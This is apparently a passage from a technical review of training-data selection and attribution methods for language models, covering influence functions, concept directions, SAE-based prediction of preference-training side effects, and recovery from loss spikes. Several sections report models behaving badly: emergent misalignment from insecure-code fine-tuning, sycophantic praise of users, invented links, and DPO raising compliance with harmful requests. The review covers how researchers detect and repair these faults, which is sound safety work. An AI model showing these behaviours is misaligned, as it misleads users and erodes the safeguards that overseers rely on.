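Solving these equations for a full run would take far too much compute, so Gu and colleagues used a 160-million-parameter proxy. They started from five checkpoints and followed 100 training steps from each on a sample of 160,000 sequences. Their target was LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully written instructions and responses. They then used a predictor with 125 million parameters to choose 50 billion tokens from 125 billion tokens of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages. Like MATES, PDS adds random noise to the ranking to keep the selected text diverse.

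Models with 1 billion parameters averaged 51.0 percent on nine benchmarks when trained on the PDS selection, against 49.3 percent when trained on random text. At 1.7 billion parameters, a model trained on the PDS selection matched random selection with half the training compute. Scoring the data took about a ninth of that run's compute, which Gu and colleagues report separately. Including it would lower the compute multiplier from 2.0 to about 1.6 for a single model. They also tried plain influence functions, which did slightly worse than random selection at both 470 million and 1 billion parameters.

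### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning pools are small enough that a team can compute a gradient for every example. LESS (Xia et al., 2024) first fine-tunes the model briefly on a random part of the pool. It trains only a small add-on to the weights, so each gradient has fewer entries, and it compresses the gradients further with random projection. It then ranks the training examples by the cosine similarity between their gradients and those of a few examples from the target task. Cosine similarity ignores a gradient's magnitude, so examples with unusually large gradients do not dominate the ranking.

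Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, compared LESS with several other methods, including their own, on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3-4B. Each method chose 5 percent of a pool built from six public instruction datasets. Averaged over five benchmarks, the best method beat a random 5 percent by 2.1 points on Llama 2 and 1.0 on Qwen3, and LESS had smaller gains. On Qwen3, a random 5 percent beat the full pool by 1.1 points, so using less data helped as much as choosing it well.

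Gu, Pang and Shen also tested whether the selections depended on the wording of the target. They wrote five versions of each target example, with the same content but slightly different wording or formatting, and compared the training sets that each version produced. For mathematics problems on Qwen3, only 13 percent of the examples that appeared in either of two LESS selections appeared in both, which means the two sets had fewer than a quarter of their examples in common. Gu, Pang and Shen raised the average overlap across tasks on Qwen3 from 40 to 49 percent, mainly by using the gradients of a single middle layer that stayed fairly stable when the wording changed.

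Problems for reinforcement learning are harder to score because they come with no fixed text to learn from. The model has to generate several attempts at each problem, and the gradient depends on which of them succeed. In tests reported in *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), generating the attempts for one training step took 320 seconds, while computing and applying the gradient took 36. Generating new attempts to score every candidate problem would therefore cancel out most of the time saved by selecting data.

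The CROPI method reuses attempts that the model generated before training began. It weights each attempt by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce it than the original model was. This works as long as training has not changed the model too much. In each phase, CROPI uses the current model to score all the usable problems in a pool of 47,000 mathematics problems, then trains on the highest-scoring 10 percent of the pool.

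A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 69.5 percent on the two targeted benchmarks after 500 steps of CROPI, while training on the full pool took 1,000 steps to reach 69.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.66x in training steps, or 2.16x including selection time. The timing excludes the initial attempts at all 47,000 problems. The target examples, up to 100 per benchmark, came from the test sets, which favours CROPI on the targeted scores. But the average on untargeted benchmarks also rose, from 27.1 to 29.6 percent for this model and from 56.7 to 59.7 percent for one with 7 billion parameters, so leakage does not explain the whole gain. On a third model, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model, CROPI made almost no difference to the untargeted scores.

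| Method | Models trained | Training data | Compared with | Reported gain | Scoring cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DsDm | Up to 1.3B parameters | About 26B tokens for the largest | Random text from C4 | 2x compute | Not included |
| MATES | 410M and 1B | 25B tokens | Random text from C4 | 1.3 and 1.1 points; about 2.3x compute at 1B | Included |
| PDS | 160M to 1.7B | 50B tokens | Random text from CommonCrawl | 1.7 points at 1B; 2x compute at 1.7B | Reported separately |
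| LESS (tested by Gu, Pang and Shen) | 4B and 7B, fine-tuned | 5 percent of the pool | A random 5 percent | Less than 1.0 and 2.1 points | Reported separately |
| CROPI | 1.5B and 7B, reinforcement learning | 10 percent of 47,000 problems per phase | The full pool | 2.66x in steps, 2.16x in time (1.5B) | Included, except for the initial attempts |

### Whether scores transfer from small models to large ones

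DsDm and PDS both used scores from a small proxy model to choose data for models about ten times larger, and performance improved at every size tested. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry argue in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) that training data influences models consistently across scale. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), however, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues cite studies on models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters in which proxy rankings diverged from more direct measures of a text's usefulness.

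A proxy can be too small. When Gu and colleagues replaced their 160-million-parameter proxy with one of 8.7 million, average accuracy fell from 45.0 to 44.0 percent, close to the 43.8 percent of DSIR, a much simpler method that matches short word sequences. They concluded that very small models' scores mainly reflect shallow patterns in the text. A larger proxy gives better scores, but they are harder for the predictor to learn and require more scored examples.

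Influence rankings differ somewhat even between models from the same family. Kachler and colleagues computed rankings with the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and compared them with those from the 4-billion-parameter version. An encoder trained on only 300 examples scored with the 4-billion-parameter model matched that model's rankings better than either smaller version did.

No published test comes close to frontier size. Gu and colleagues fitted curves to the loss of their models and used them to predict that PDS would lower the loss of a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, from 2.851 to 2.838. The extrapolation is more than 200-fold in model size and 300-fold in data. It also assumes a pool of nearly 40 trillion tokens, since PDS keeps only 40 percent of the text. Small differences in loss can be worth a lot of compute at that scale, but the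 error in the fitted curves could easily be larger than 0.013.

### Whether past influence predicts future value

A document may be of little use once a model has learned from it. Other documents become useful only when the model has learned enough to make sense of them. Matlin and colleagues therefore define the value of a data change relative to the current checkpoint, the rest of the data mix and the remaining training budget.

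MATES shows that a document's influence can change quickly during training. Yu and colleagues ranked the same 80,000 documents by influence at several checkpoints. A Wikipedia passage about an American football game was near the top at step 20,000 but had fallen to rank 22,998 by step 30,000. The model seemed to benefit from simple stories at first, then from factual text and later from more specialised material, although this is based on a handful of examples. Predictors trained at only one checkpoint, either step 10,000 or step 50,000, never exceeded a correlation of 0.5 with measured influence, while the regularly updated predictor reached about 0.7. Selecting data with the fixed predictors also lowered accuracy, especially early in training.

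Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A model trained for 1,000 steps on problems chosen once by influence scored 68.7 percent on the targeted benchmarks. Training on the full pool gave 69.4 percent, and CROPI, which repeats the selection, gave 70.3 percent.

PDS selects data only once for the whole run and still does well, apparently because its scores cover a long stretch of early training. Using checkpoints from the first half of a run raised average accuracy from 43.2 percent with random selection to 45.0 percent, while using checkpoints from the second half raised it only to 43.4. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model explores widely early on and later settles into a solution, so early scores can still steer it towards a better one. If this holds more generally, the final checkpoint, often the only one a developer releases, is a poor basis for choosing a new model's training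 data.

Methods for tracking influence over a training run are developing quickly. Matlin and colleagues cite the stagewise attribution of Lee and colleagues (2026), which tracks influence through the stages of training. They also cite work by Nishida and colleagues. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how far data moves a model towards its final weights, without using a target task, and found that the contributions shift over the run. Matlin and colleagues note that progress towards the final weights does not prove that the model has gained any particular ability.

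### Whether a document is the right unit

Most selection methods keep or drop whole documents. This worked poorly in *IF-Guide* (2025), where Coalson and colleagues tried to make a model less toxic. According to Matlin and colleagues, Coalson's team trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to find the documents that contributed most to toxic outputs. Dropping the top 10 percent reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33 percent but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by 21 percent.

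Only some of the high-scoring documents contained toxic passages. Others scored highly because they contained common function words that also appear in toxic text, or a few odd tokens in otherwise harmless passages. Coalson and colleagues therefore scored individual tokens and subtracted their influence on non-toxic prompts, which removed much of what toxic and non-toxic text share. They then found clusters of high-scoring tokens and penalised the model during pretraining for predicting them. The penalty affected only 2 percent of the tokens but made toxicity 4 to 10 times lower in models with up to 1 billion parameters, with little loss of fluency.

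Scoring tokens instead of documents may not account for all of this improvement. Coalson and colleagues also changed the scoring formula, and penalising a token does more than deleting it, because the model learns to avoid it. Still, the token scores clearly provided usable information that the document scores obscured. The selections from the 160-million-parameter model also worked for larger models, but only on the same text, so they don't show that a developer could apply the findings to a new corpus. The study also doesn't show that influence scores were worth the compute, since an ordinary classifier for toxic tokens might have done as well.

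The unit being scored can also be too broad. If a developer scores all web forums together, the effects of useful and harmful forums may cancel out. MATES instead adds up the scores of single documents, but this ignores interactions between them, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comparisons with cheaper selectors

Many developers select data by its resemblance to text they already consider good. The developers of GPT-3 and PaLM, for instance, used a classifier trained to recognise such text. When Engstrom and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on text chosen by a similar classifier, the models averaged 35.6 percent, slightly below the 36.3 percent for models trained on random text. Models trained on DSIR's selections did slightly worse than both. For SQuAD, the classifier and DSIR chose clean, encyclopedic prose, whereas DsDm's choices included a sofa advertisement that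 posed a question. Giving the classifier and DSIR the same targets as DsDm did not improve their results.

Other simple methods do better. Yu and colleagues ran MATES against several of them, with the compute for selection included in every total. These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model:

| Selection method | Average accuracy (percent) | Total compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|
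| Random | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| DSIR (word-sequence matching) | 46.3 | 17.7 |
| DsDm, with LAMBADA as the only target | 46.7 | 22.0 |
| QuRating (a model's ratings of educational value) | 46.9 | 37.7 |
| SemDeDup (removing near-duplicates by meaning) | 47.1 | 19.1 |
| MATES | 47.5 | 20.0 |

Removing near-duplicates with SemDeDup gave nearly two thirds of the gain of MATES, with less extra compute and no influence scores. But the differences between the better methods are small compared with the errors on the benchmarks, and SemDeDup hardly beat random selection in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues. DsDm also did much worse here than in its own paper, though Yu and colleagues used only one of its three targets. They also tested LESS on the 410-million-parameter model, where it took nearly 40 times the compute of ordinary pretraining and gained 0.1 points. LESS was designed for small fine-tuning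 pools, and this result shows that such a method can work badly on a huge pool.

All three pretraining papers measure their multipliers against random samples of web text that had received only basic cleaning. A developer today would start from a more heavily filtered corpus, such as the one that Li and colleagues released with DataComp-LM (2024), a testbed for comparing curation strategies. Gu and colleagues measured their models' loss on text from this corpus but did not train a baseline on it. It is therefore unclear how much influence selection would add to a good existing filter. The three papers also don't compare influence selection with perplexity filters, which keep or drop text according to how well a small model predicts it, or with mixture regression, in which a team trains many small models on different data mixes and fits a formula that predicts the best mix. Each paper drew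 its candidates from a single web corpus, so there was no mix of sources to adjust.

How much data a team has also affects whether filtering helps. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters in which training on unfiltered text began to work better than training on filtered text once the filtered text had been repeated too often. PDS did better with limited data. Gu and colleagues kept a quarter of a pool of 50 billion tokens and trained on it four times, which worked better than training once on the whole pool. Keeping an eighth and repeating it eight times worked less well.

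For fine-tuning, a strong alternative to influence scores is to compare activations. A team runs the candidate and target examples through the model and keeps the candidates whose activations are most similar to the targets'. According to Kachler and colleagues, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that one such method, RDS+, can beat influence-based selection when more examples are selected. RDS+ did worse than every gradient method when Kachler and colleagues tested how well it reproduced influence rankings, so it can apparently find good training data without approximating influence.

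Influence methods have a clearer lead when the task is to find particular examples. Kachler and colleagues ran two such tasks from DATE-LM (2025), a benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, on a 1-billion-parameter model. In one, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among 10,000. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores below 0.01, LESS reached 0.66, activation similarity 0.40 and keyword search 0.29. DataInf, which adds an estimate of curvature, reached only 0.15. In the other task, LESS ranked 50 percent of the sentences that stated a given fact among its top 50, against 35 percent for keyword search. Keyword search had done best, however, in the pretraining corpora that Chang and colleagues studied. Influcoder came close to LESS on both tasks and took far less time, even counting its own training. Finding the right examples does not guarantee that a model trained on them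 will be more capable.

### Turning scores into reusable rules

An influence ranking covers only the scored documents, and it goes out of date as the model learns. Matlin and colleagues therefore think developers should use attribution mainly to discover which properties make text useful. Suppose the highest-scoring pages in one corpus explain each step of an argument before using it. A team could train a lightweight classifier to recognise such pages and run it on any new corpus without computing more gradients.

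Such a rule needs several kinds of evidence. A score suggests that a document contributed, but not why, since topic, layout, source or a repeated phrase could all produce the same ranking. Even an explanation that predicts the scores of new documents may not predict what happens when a team changes the training data. If the change helps, it may do so for a different reason than the team expected. IF-Guide gathered several of these kinds of evidence but did not test its findings on a new corpus.

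Matlin and colleagues describe a test that gives each method the same total resources, but they report no experiments of their own. A team would compute influence on one corpus of about 10 billion tokens, turn the results into a rule and apply it to a separate corpus of 20 billion. It would then train a 1-billion-parameter model on 10 billion selected tokens. The test would compare this approach with perplexity filters, quality classifiers, similarity to the target tasks and adjusted mixes on the same corpus. For these alternatives, the compute that the attribution team used for discovery could go toward extra training tokens or trying more mixes. The test would also cap the time people spend reading documents, for example at eight hours.

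To pass, the rule would have to beat the best rival by a statistically significant margin, over at least three training runs, on tasks not used to find it. It also could not lower accuracy on other benchmarks by more than about half a point or raise perplexity by more than about 1 percent. If rules from attribution failed this test for two different abilities, Matlin and colleagues would consider their position refuted at that scale.

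The qualification about scale is important because finding a selection rule takes a lot of compute relative to a small test. Computing gradients for all 10 billion tokens at ten checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model would take roughly ten times the compute of the final training run. Competing methods could be given all of that compute for more training. If a developer reused the rule in many larger runs, the compute used to find it would be a much smaller share of the total, so a rule could do worse than its competitors in the small test and still be useful.

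## Finding and repairing bad data through a model's internal features

An influence score doesn't show what about a document matters, so some researchers start with a property the model represents, such as flattery or refusal, and look for training data that would strengthen it.

Many such properties seem to correspond to a direction in the model's activations. The activations at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, and a direction is a list of the same length. The dot product of the two, called the projection, tends to be high when the property is present. The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations for responses that show the property, then subtract the average for responses that do not. The weights of a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations, also give a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. It is a second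 network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features track something recognisable, such as legal language.

Before training, a team runs each example through the model and uses these directions to work out which concepts the data would strengthen. It can then read the examples that would strengthen unwanted concepts and remove or rewrite them, or adjust the training.

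### From a test example to a concept

Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are directions for character traits such as "evil" or sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a team can extract one automatically from a plain description of the trait. To screen a training example, the team compares the training answer with the answer the model would have given anyway:

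projection difference = v · (activations of the training answer − activations of the model's own answer)

Here v is the persona vector. Suppose a training answer about a massacre has a projection of 0.9 on the "evil" vector because of its subject. If the model's own answer to the same question also has a projection of 0.9, the difference is zero, and training on the example should not make the model more evil. If, for another question, the training answer has a projection of 0.9 but the model's own answer has only 0.2, the difference is 0.7 and the example is worth inspecting.

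Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, connected persona vectors to influence functions. They work mostly at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and EleutherAI. An ordinary influence function measures the effect on a particular test answer, so the top-scoring examples may share its wording rather than its character. Kowal and colleagues replaced the test answer with a concept direction:

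concept influence of z = (gradient of v · activations on a test prompt) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of z)

Kowal and colleagues estimated the inverse Hessian with EK-FAC, as in ordinary influence functions, so the change improves the target but doesn't save compute. To save compute, they simplified the formula in steps. First they replaced the inverse Hessian with the identity, which ignores curvature. Then they ignored differences between texts in how a weight change affects the activations. This leaves the dot product of v with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations. If that gradient is roughly proportional to the gap between the training answer and the model's own answer, the result is the projection difference. Leaving out the model's own answer gives an even simpler score, the dot product of v with the training answer's activations, which they call the Vector Filter.

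These steps explain why the short formulas might work, but they rely on strong assumptions, and only retraining can show whether the rankings are any good. The short formulas are much faster. For 1,000 examples, the Vector Filter took 57 seconds and the projection difference took 142, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence and 1,161 for ordinary influence functions. The last two figures exclude the time for fitting the curvature.

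Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad half was offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or school mathematics with planted errors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the data, removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how evil the answers were on a scale from 0 to 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset. When they instead trained a model only on the most influential 10 to 20 percent of the insecure-code set, the evil score was about 10, compared with about 1 for the full set.

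The faster scores did well when the bad data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with offensive opinions. They did much worse on the mathematics errors, which don't resemble evil behaviour even if training on many of them produces it. The Vector Filter sometimes failed to find these harmful examples at all.

In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a public set of more than 10,000 human-written conversation trees, a few percent of them toxic. According to the paper's text, they used Qwen2-7B because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions too well for the test, but a figure caption lists the model as Qwen2.5-7B.

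| Training data | Instruction-following score | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | 0.5 |
| All of OASST1 (English) | 67 | 2.3 |
| Safest 5 percent by the Vector Filter | 67 | 0.8 |

The filtered model was safer than the model trained on everything and reached the same capability score with a twentieth of the data. The persona vector may have little to do with how little data was needed, since Gu, Pang and Shen found that a random 5 percent of an instruction pool also did at least as well as the whole pool on Qwen3. The main comparisons were between attribution methods, so they do not show whether a language model asked to find toxic conversations would have chosen an equally good 5 percent.

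### Predicting what preference training will teach

Much of a chatbot's manner comes from preference data. Each example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The examples don't include the reason one response is better, so if raters prefer helpful answers and those answers also have more bold text, the model learns both to be helpful and to use more bold text.

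In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict these side effects before training. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into Silico, a product it sells to model developers. Their main dataset was Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs from Ai2, the institute behind the open OLMo models. They trained an SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B after the model's first round of fine-tuning on demonstrations.

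Their procedure starts by recording which SAE features are active on the chosen and rejected responses. It groups features that tend to appear together, because a single feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour. It also groups preference pairs that involve similar concepts, ignoring which of the two responses contains them. Within each group of pairs, it then calculates

preference for a concept = share of pairs with it only in the chosen response − share with it only in the rejected response

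and subtracts the average for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction is necessary because chosen responses may be longer, which makes many features look preferred everywhere. As an invented example, take a group of pairs about illegal requests. If refusal appears only in the chosen response in 20 percent of them and only in the rejected response in 50 percent, the preference is −0.3. If the average elsewhere is +0.1, the final figure is −0.4, and the researchers would expect training to make the model refuse such requests less often. They keep only results that have the same sign in both halves of the data.

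To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO, sampled responses before and after, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions had an R² of 0.9, meaning that they accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the changes. This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the researchers could foresee 90 percent of a model's new behaviours, because they used SAE features for both the prediction and the measurement and took the test prompts from Dolci itself. They could also have predicted some of the changes, such as more bold text, by counting asterisks in the training data.

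A second version of the analysis looks for changes that depend on the type of prompt, and its R² was lower, at 0.58. A typical group of prompts made up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. But this version found behaviours that a developer would be unlikely to test for. After training, the model praised users who asked pseudo-profound physics questions and gave more links in answer to sensitive questions. It also became willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

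Goodfire's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that this method works better than having a language model read the dataset, because reading the data only supports a guess about what training will teach, while the features measure it directly. The paper's main experiments don't include that comparison. The method also relies on a language model, GPT-5-mini, to read samples from each group and describe what they have in common. The features may still be useful for sorting 260,000 pairs into groups small enough to read.

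### Changing what the model learns

In theory, preference training changes the probability of each response according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting behaviour. Suppose that β is 1 and that two answers are equally likely and equally good, but one has bold text, which adds 0.7 to its reward. After training, the bold answer is exp(0.7), or about 2, times as likely as the plain one. Reward shaping subtracts λ × (concept score) from the reward. If the bold answer's concept score is 0.7 higher, λ = 1 makes the two equally likely again, and λ = 2 makes the bold answer half as likely as the plain one. A developer can therefore reverse a lesson in the data as well as cancel it.

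Bhalla and colleagues compared this with three other interventions. The first is filtering out the examples or individual tokens that carry the concept. The second, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait during training and removes the instruction afterwards, which makes the model less likely to adopt the trait generally. The third, activation steering, serves the same purpose by adding the concept direction to the activations during training.

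To create a test with a known answer, the researchers added mentions of goblins to the training data. They rewrote the responses to 5 percent of the fine-tuning prompts to mention goblins and added preference pairs that rewarded such mentions for 5 percent of the DPO prompts. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to benchmark questions, and all four interventions greatly reduced this. The researchers derived the goblin direction from examples written for the purpose, so the experiment tests the repair of a known fault more than the discovery of an unknown one. Goodfire says that its pipeline also identified the goblin mentions, but a word search would have found them too. The researchers also planted broader traits, such as overconfidence, that have no telltale words, and token filtering did worse than the other methods on these.

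The more important repair concerned safety. DPO on Dolci raised benchmark scores but made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially those framed as a story. Many preference pairs had rewarded this behavior. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only intervention that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added. Compared with ordinary DPO, it made models safer with little loss of capability, but it did not make them more capable. Inoculation prompting did not work reliably on this problem. Activation steering worked poorly at first, and the trained models responded less to the refusal direction than they had before training. Applying the steering to the rejected responses instead of the chosen ones helped.

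In its own account of the work, Ai2 (2026) reports that Goodfire traced part of the safety regression to individual pairs in Ai2's Dolci dataset in which the preferred response complied with a harmful request. Ai2 credits the open data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes for making this possible, since the researchers could change one component and compare the result with the official OLMo checkpoints. Ai2 relays Goodfire's findings without describing an independent replication, and it has an interest in showing what open models are good for.

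The prompt-specific faults were harder to repair. Bhalla and colleagues tried to fix four of them, and their interventions reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Nearly all of those links were invented, and even after the best intervention the model produced more of them than before DPO. To reduce the fan fiction, the researchers used a text search to remove matching preference pairs, but DPO still strengthened the behaviour. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the earlier fine-tuning data. They attribute the result to other fan fiction in the preference data, which reinforced what the model had already learned.

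Related concepts are also hard to separate. When the researchers tried to reduce only one kind of formatting, such as bold text or tables, the others usually declined too. Linear probes behaved like detectors of formatting in general. SAE features were more specific but removed less of the target formatting, perhaps because the SAE had split "bold" into several narrower features and the researchers had found only some of them. In another experiment, making a model more playful worked well, but benchmark accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention.

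### Tracing a circuit to its training data

A team can also ask which training data builds a particular component of the network. One such component is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head raises the probability that the model predicts "Potter" next. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads underlie much of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in its prompt to predict what follows.

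Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the influence formula to estimate how each training sample affects a measure of how strongly a head behaves as an induction head. They counted only the gradients for that head's weights and used EK-FAC for the curvature. They then retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters through the stage of pretraining in which induction heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the data, delayed the formation of these heads, and repeating those samples sped it up. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

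The influential text was highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, database records and junk such as the same four letters over and over. A quality filter might discard much of this. But no small set of documents was essential. The heads kept developing when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the samples during the critical period, and models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores.

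Next, Chen and colleagues took the 2,000 most influential samples for the 14-million-parameter model and asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to describe the samples' patterns and write programs that generate similar text. They added this synthetic data while training all four models.

| Model | Induction score without synthetic data | With synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
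| Pythia-31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Synthetic data based on the 160-million-parameter model's own influential samples raised that model's score only to 0.521, less than synthetic data based on the smallest model's influential samples did. In a further test on the smallest model, synthetic data worked better than natural influential text for up to about 50,000 added samples, but natural text worked better at 100,000, probably because the generated patterns lacked variety.

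In the experiments with natural data, in-context learning, measured by how much lower the loss is late in a long text than near its beginning, rose and fell with the induction heads. The synthetic data made the heads form faster, but it made no clear difference to the overall language-modelling loss or to the recall of facts. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that the intervention does no harm, but it also means that faster induction heads did not produce a generally better model. They also traced influential samples in OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but retraining at that size was too expensive, so nobody knows whether the synthetic data would speed up induction heads in those models.

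An ordinary classifier could not have shown that the samples affect this particular component. But a developer who knows this and wants more repetitive text could probably find it with a simple measure, such as how well a document compresses.

### Comparisons with classifiers and language models

The most direct comparison comes from *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026). (Aranguri works at Goodfire.) They studied OLMo 2 7B, which was trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. By grouping changes in the model's responses with preference pairs that pushed its activations in the same direction, they discovered that the model refused harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added an innocent instruction, such as a word limit. Before DPO, it had almost never complied in either case.

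Xiao and Aranguri built a direction for this behaviour from 150 prompts and ranked every preference pair by how closely the difference between its two responses matched that direction. For comparison, they had a language model rate each response's toxicity and ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. They also adapted LESS, the gradient method for selecting fine-tuning data. Then they removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. Without any removal, the model complied with 7.63 percent of the harmful requests in the test.

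| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | none |
| LESS | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | $320 |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | $500 |
| Concept direction | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | $30 |

Choosing which pairs to remove with the language model worked best for small removals, while using the concept direction worked best for large ones. These differences are uncertain, because removing random pairs produced rates from 6.67 to 8.18 percent. That range suggests that retraining alone can change the rate by more than the 0.75 points separating the two methods at 30,000 pairs.

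The cost comparison also leaves out the work of building the direction. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 and sampled 100 responses to each, with and without the added instruction, from the models before and after DPO. A language model then rated all of these responses, about 3.2 million in total. At the price per response implied by the $500 ranking, the ratings would have cost around $2,000. The search also required a model that had already been through DPO, whereas a language model can rate the toxicity of the data before any training. But someone had to notice the fault first, and the activations helped with that.

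In all these filtering experiments, scores on mathematics and instruction-following stayed about the same. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30,000 pairs, instead of deleting them, cut harmful compliance to 1.66 percent but lowered the mathematics score from 72.5 to about 68 percent.

The strongest repair did not lower the mathematics score. The dataset's responses came from 20 language models, and Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four whose chosen responses were most over-represented among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. This worked best when they scored each pair by its closest match to any one of the 150 prompts, instead of to the prompts' average. Harmful compliance fell to 1.17 percent, and the mathematics score was 74.2 percent.

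A text classifier is hard to beat when developers already know what they want to remove and it is easy to recognize from the text. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes knowledge relevant to biological weapons from pretraining data. A keyword search flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list, and a small text classifier examines only those. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 percent of the compute for training the model. Running the whole corpus through the model to record its activations would take about a third of the training compute, since a forward pass takes roughly a third of the computation of a training step. Internal features are therefore far more practical for fine-tuning and preference data, which are small, than for pretraining data.

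The case for using internal features is stronger when an example looks harmless but would still change the model. *DataShield* (2026) targets ordinary instruction data that weakens a model's safeguards. It subtracts the average activations for refusing harmful requests from those for complying with them, and uses the resulting direction to filter the data before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also reports that persona vectors can flag examples that language-model filters miss.

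Frontier developers have published little about how they trace odd behaviours to data, and the fullest account, from OpenAI, describes mostly simple tools. When OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins, it first counted words and found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. Researchers then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward for the "Nerdy" personality favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many more examples, as well as suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction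 to Codex to reduce mentions of goblins.

The account mentions no probes or SAE features, and the investigators hardly needed them, because the word "goblin" is easy to search for. By contrast, Anthropic found the data behind Claude Opus 4.6's Russian answers through the model's activations.

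## Detecting loss spikes and recovering a failing run

Engineers repair data before a run starts or after it ends. During a run, they have to decide quickly whether to let it continue, restart it from a checkpoint, skip some data or lower the learning rate. Any of these choices can waste compute, and engineers usually make them without knowing what caused the problem.

### OPT-175B and PaLM

One of the fullest early records of this work comes from Meta's training of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 992 GPUs for about two months at the end of 2021 and later released the on-call engineers' logbook. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures alone led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones.

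The loss also diverged several times, meaning that it rose and did not come back down. The engineers responded by lowering the learning rate and restarting from an earlier checkpoint, which they chose by looking at the size of the final layer's activations and the loss scale. The loss scale is a number that keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero when a model trains in a 16-bit format. The program multiplies the loss by it before computing gradients, divides the gradients by it afterwards, and lowers it whenever the gradients become too large for the format. When OPT's loss diverged, the loss scale tended to fall sharply towards zero while the activations grew. The engineers therefore looked for restart points where the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activations shrank. These measurements did not explain why the run kept diverging.

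They tried other remedies during the run, with mixed results. Resetting the loss scale rescued the run from some divergences but not all. Switching to a simpler optimizer stalled progress, so they switched back. Tightening gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient whose overall size exceeds a limit, helped early in training.

*OPT 175B*, a web page that collects facts about the run, estimates that the job was running only 52 to 59 percent of the time, because it needed about 33 days of computation but took 56 to 63 days. The lost time includes hardware failures and all other interruptions, so the time lost to divergences alone is unknown. The estimate also assumes that the GPUs always worked at the highest speed Meta reported, so the true uptime was probably somewhat higher. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a smoother run of similar size, in which a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters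 had a single loss spike and quickly recovered.

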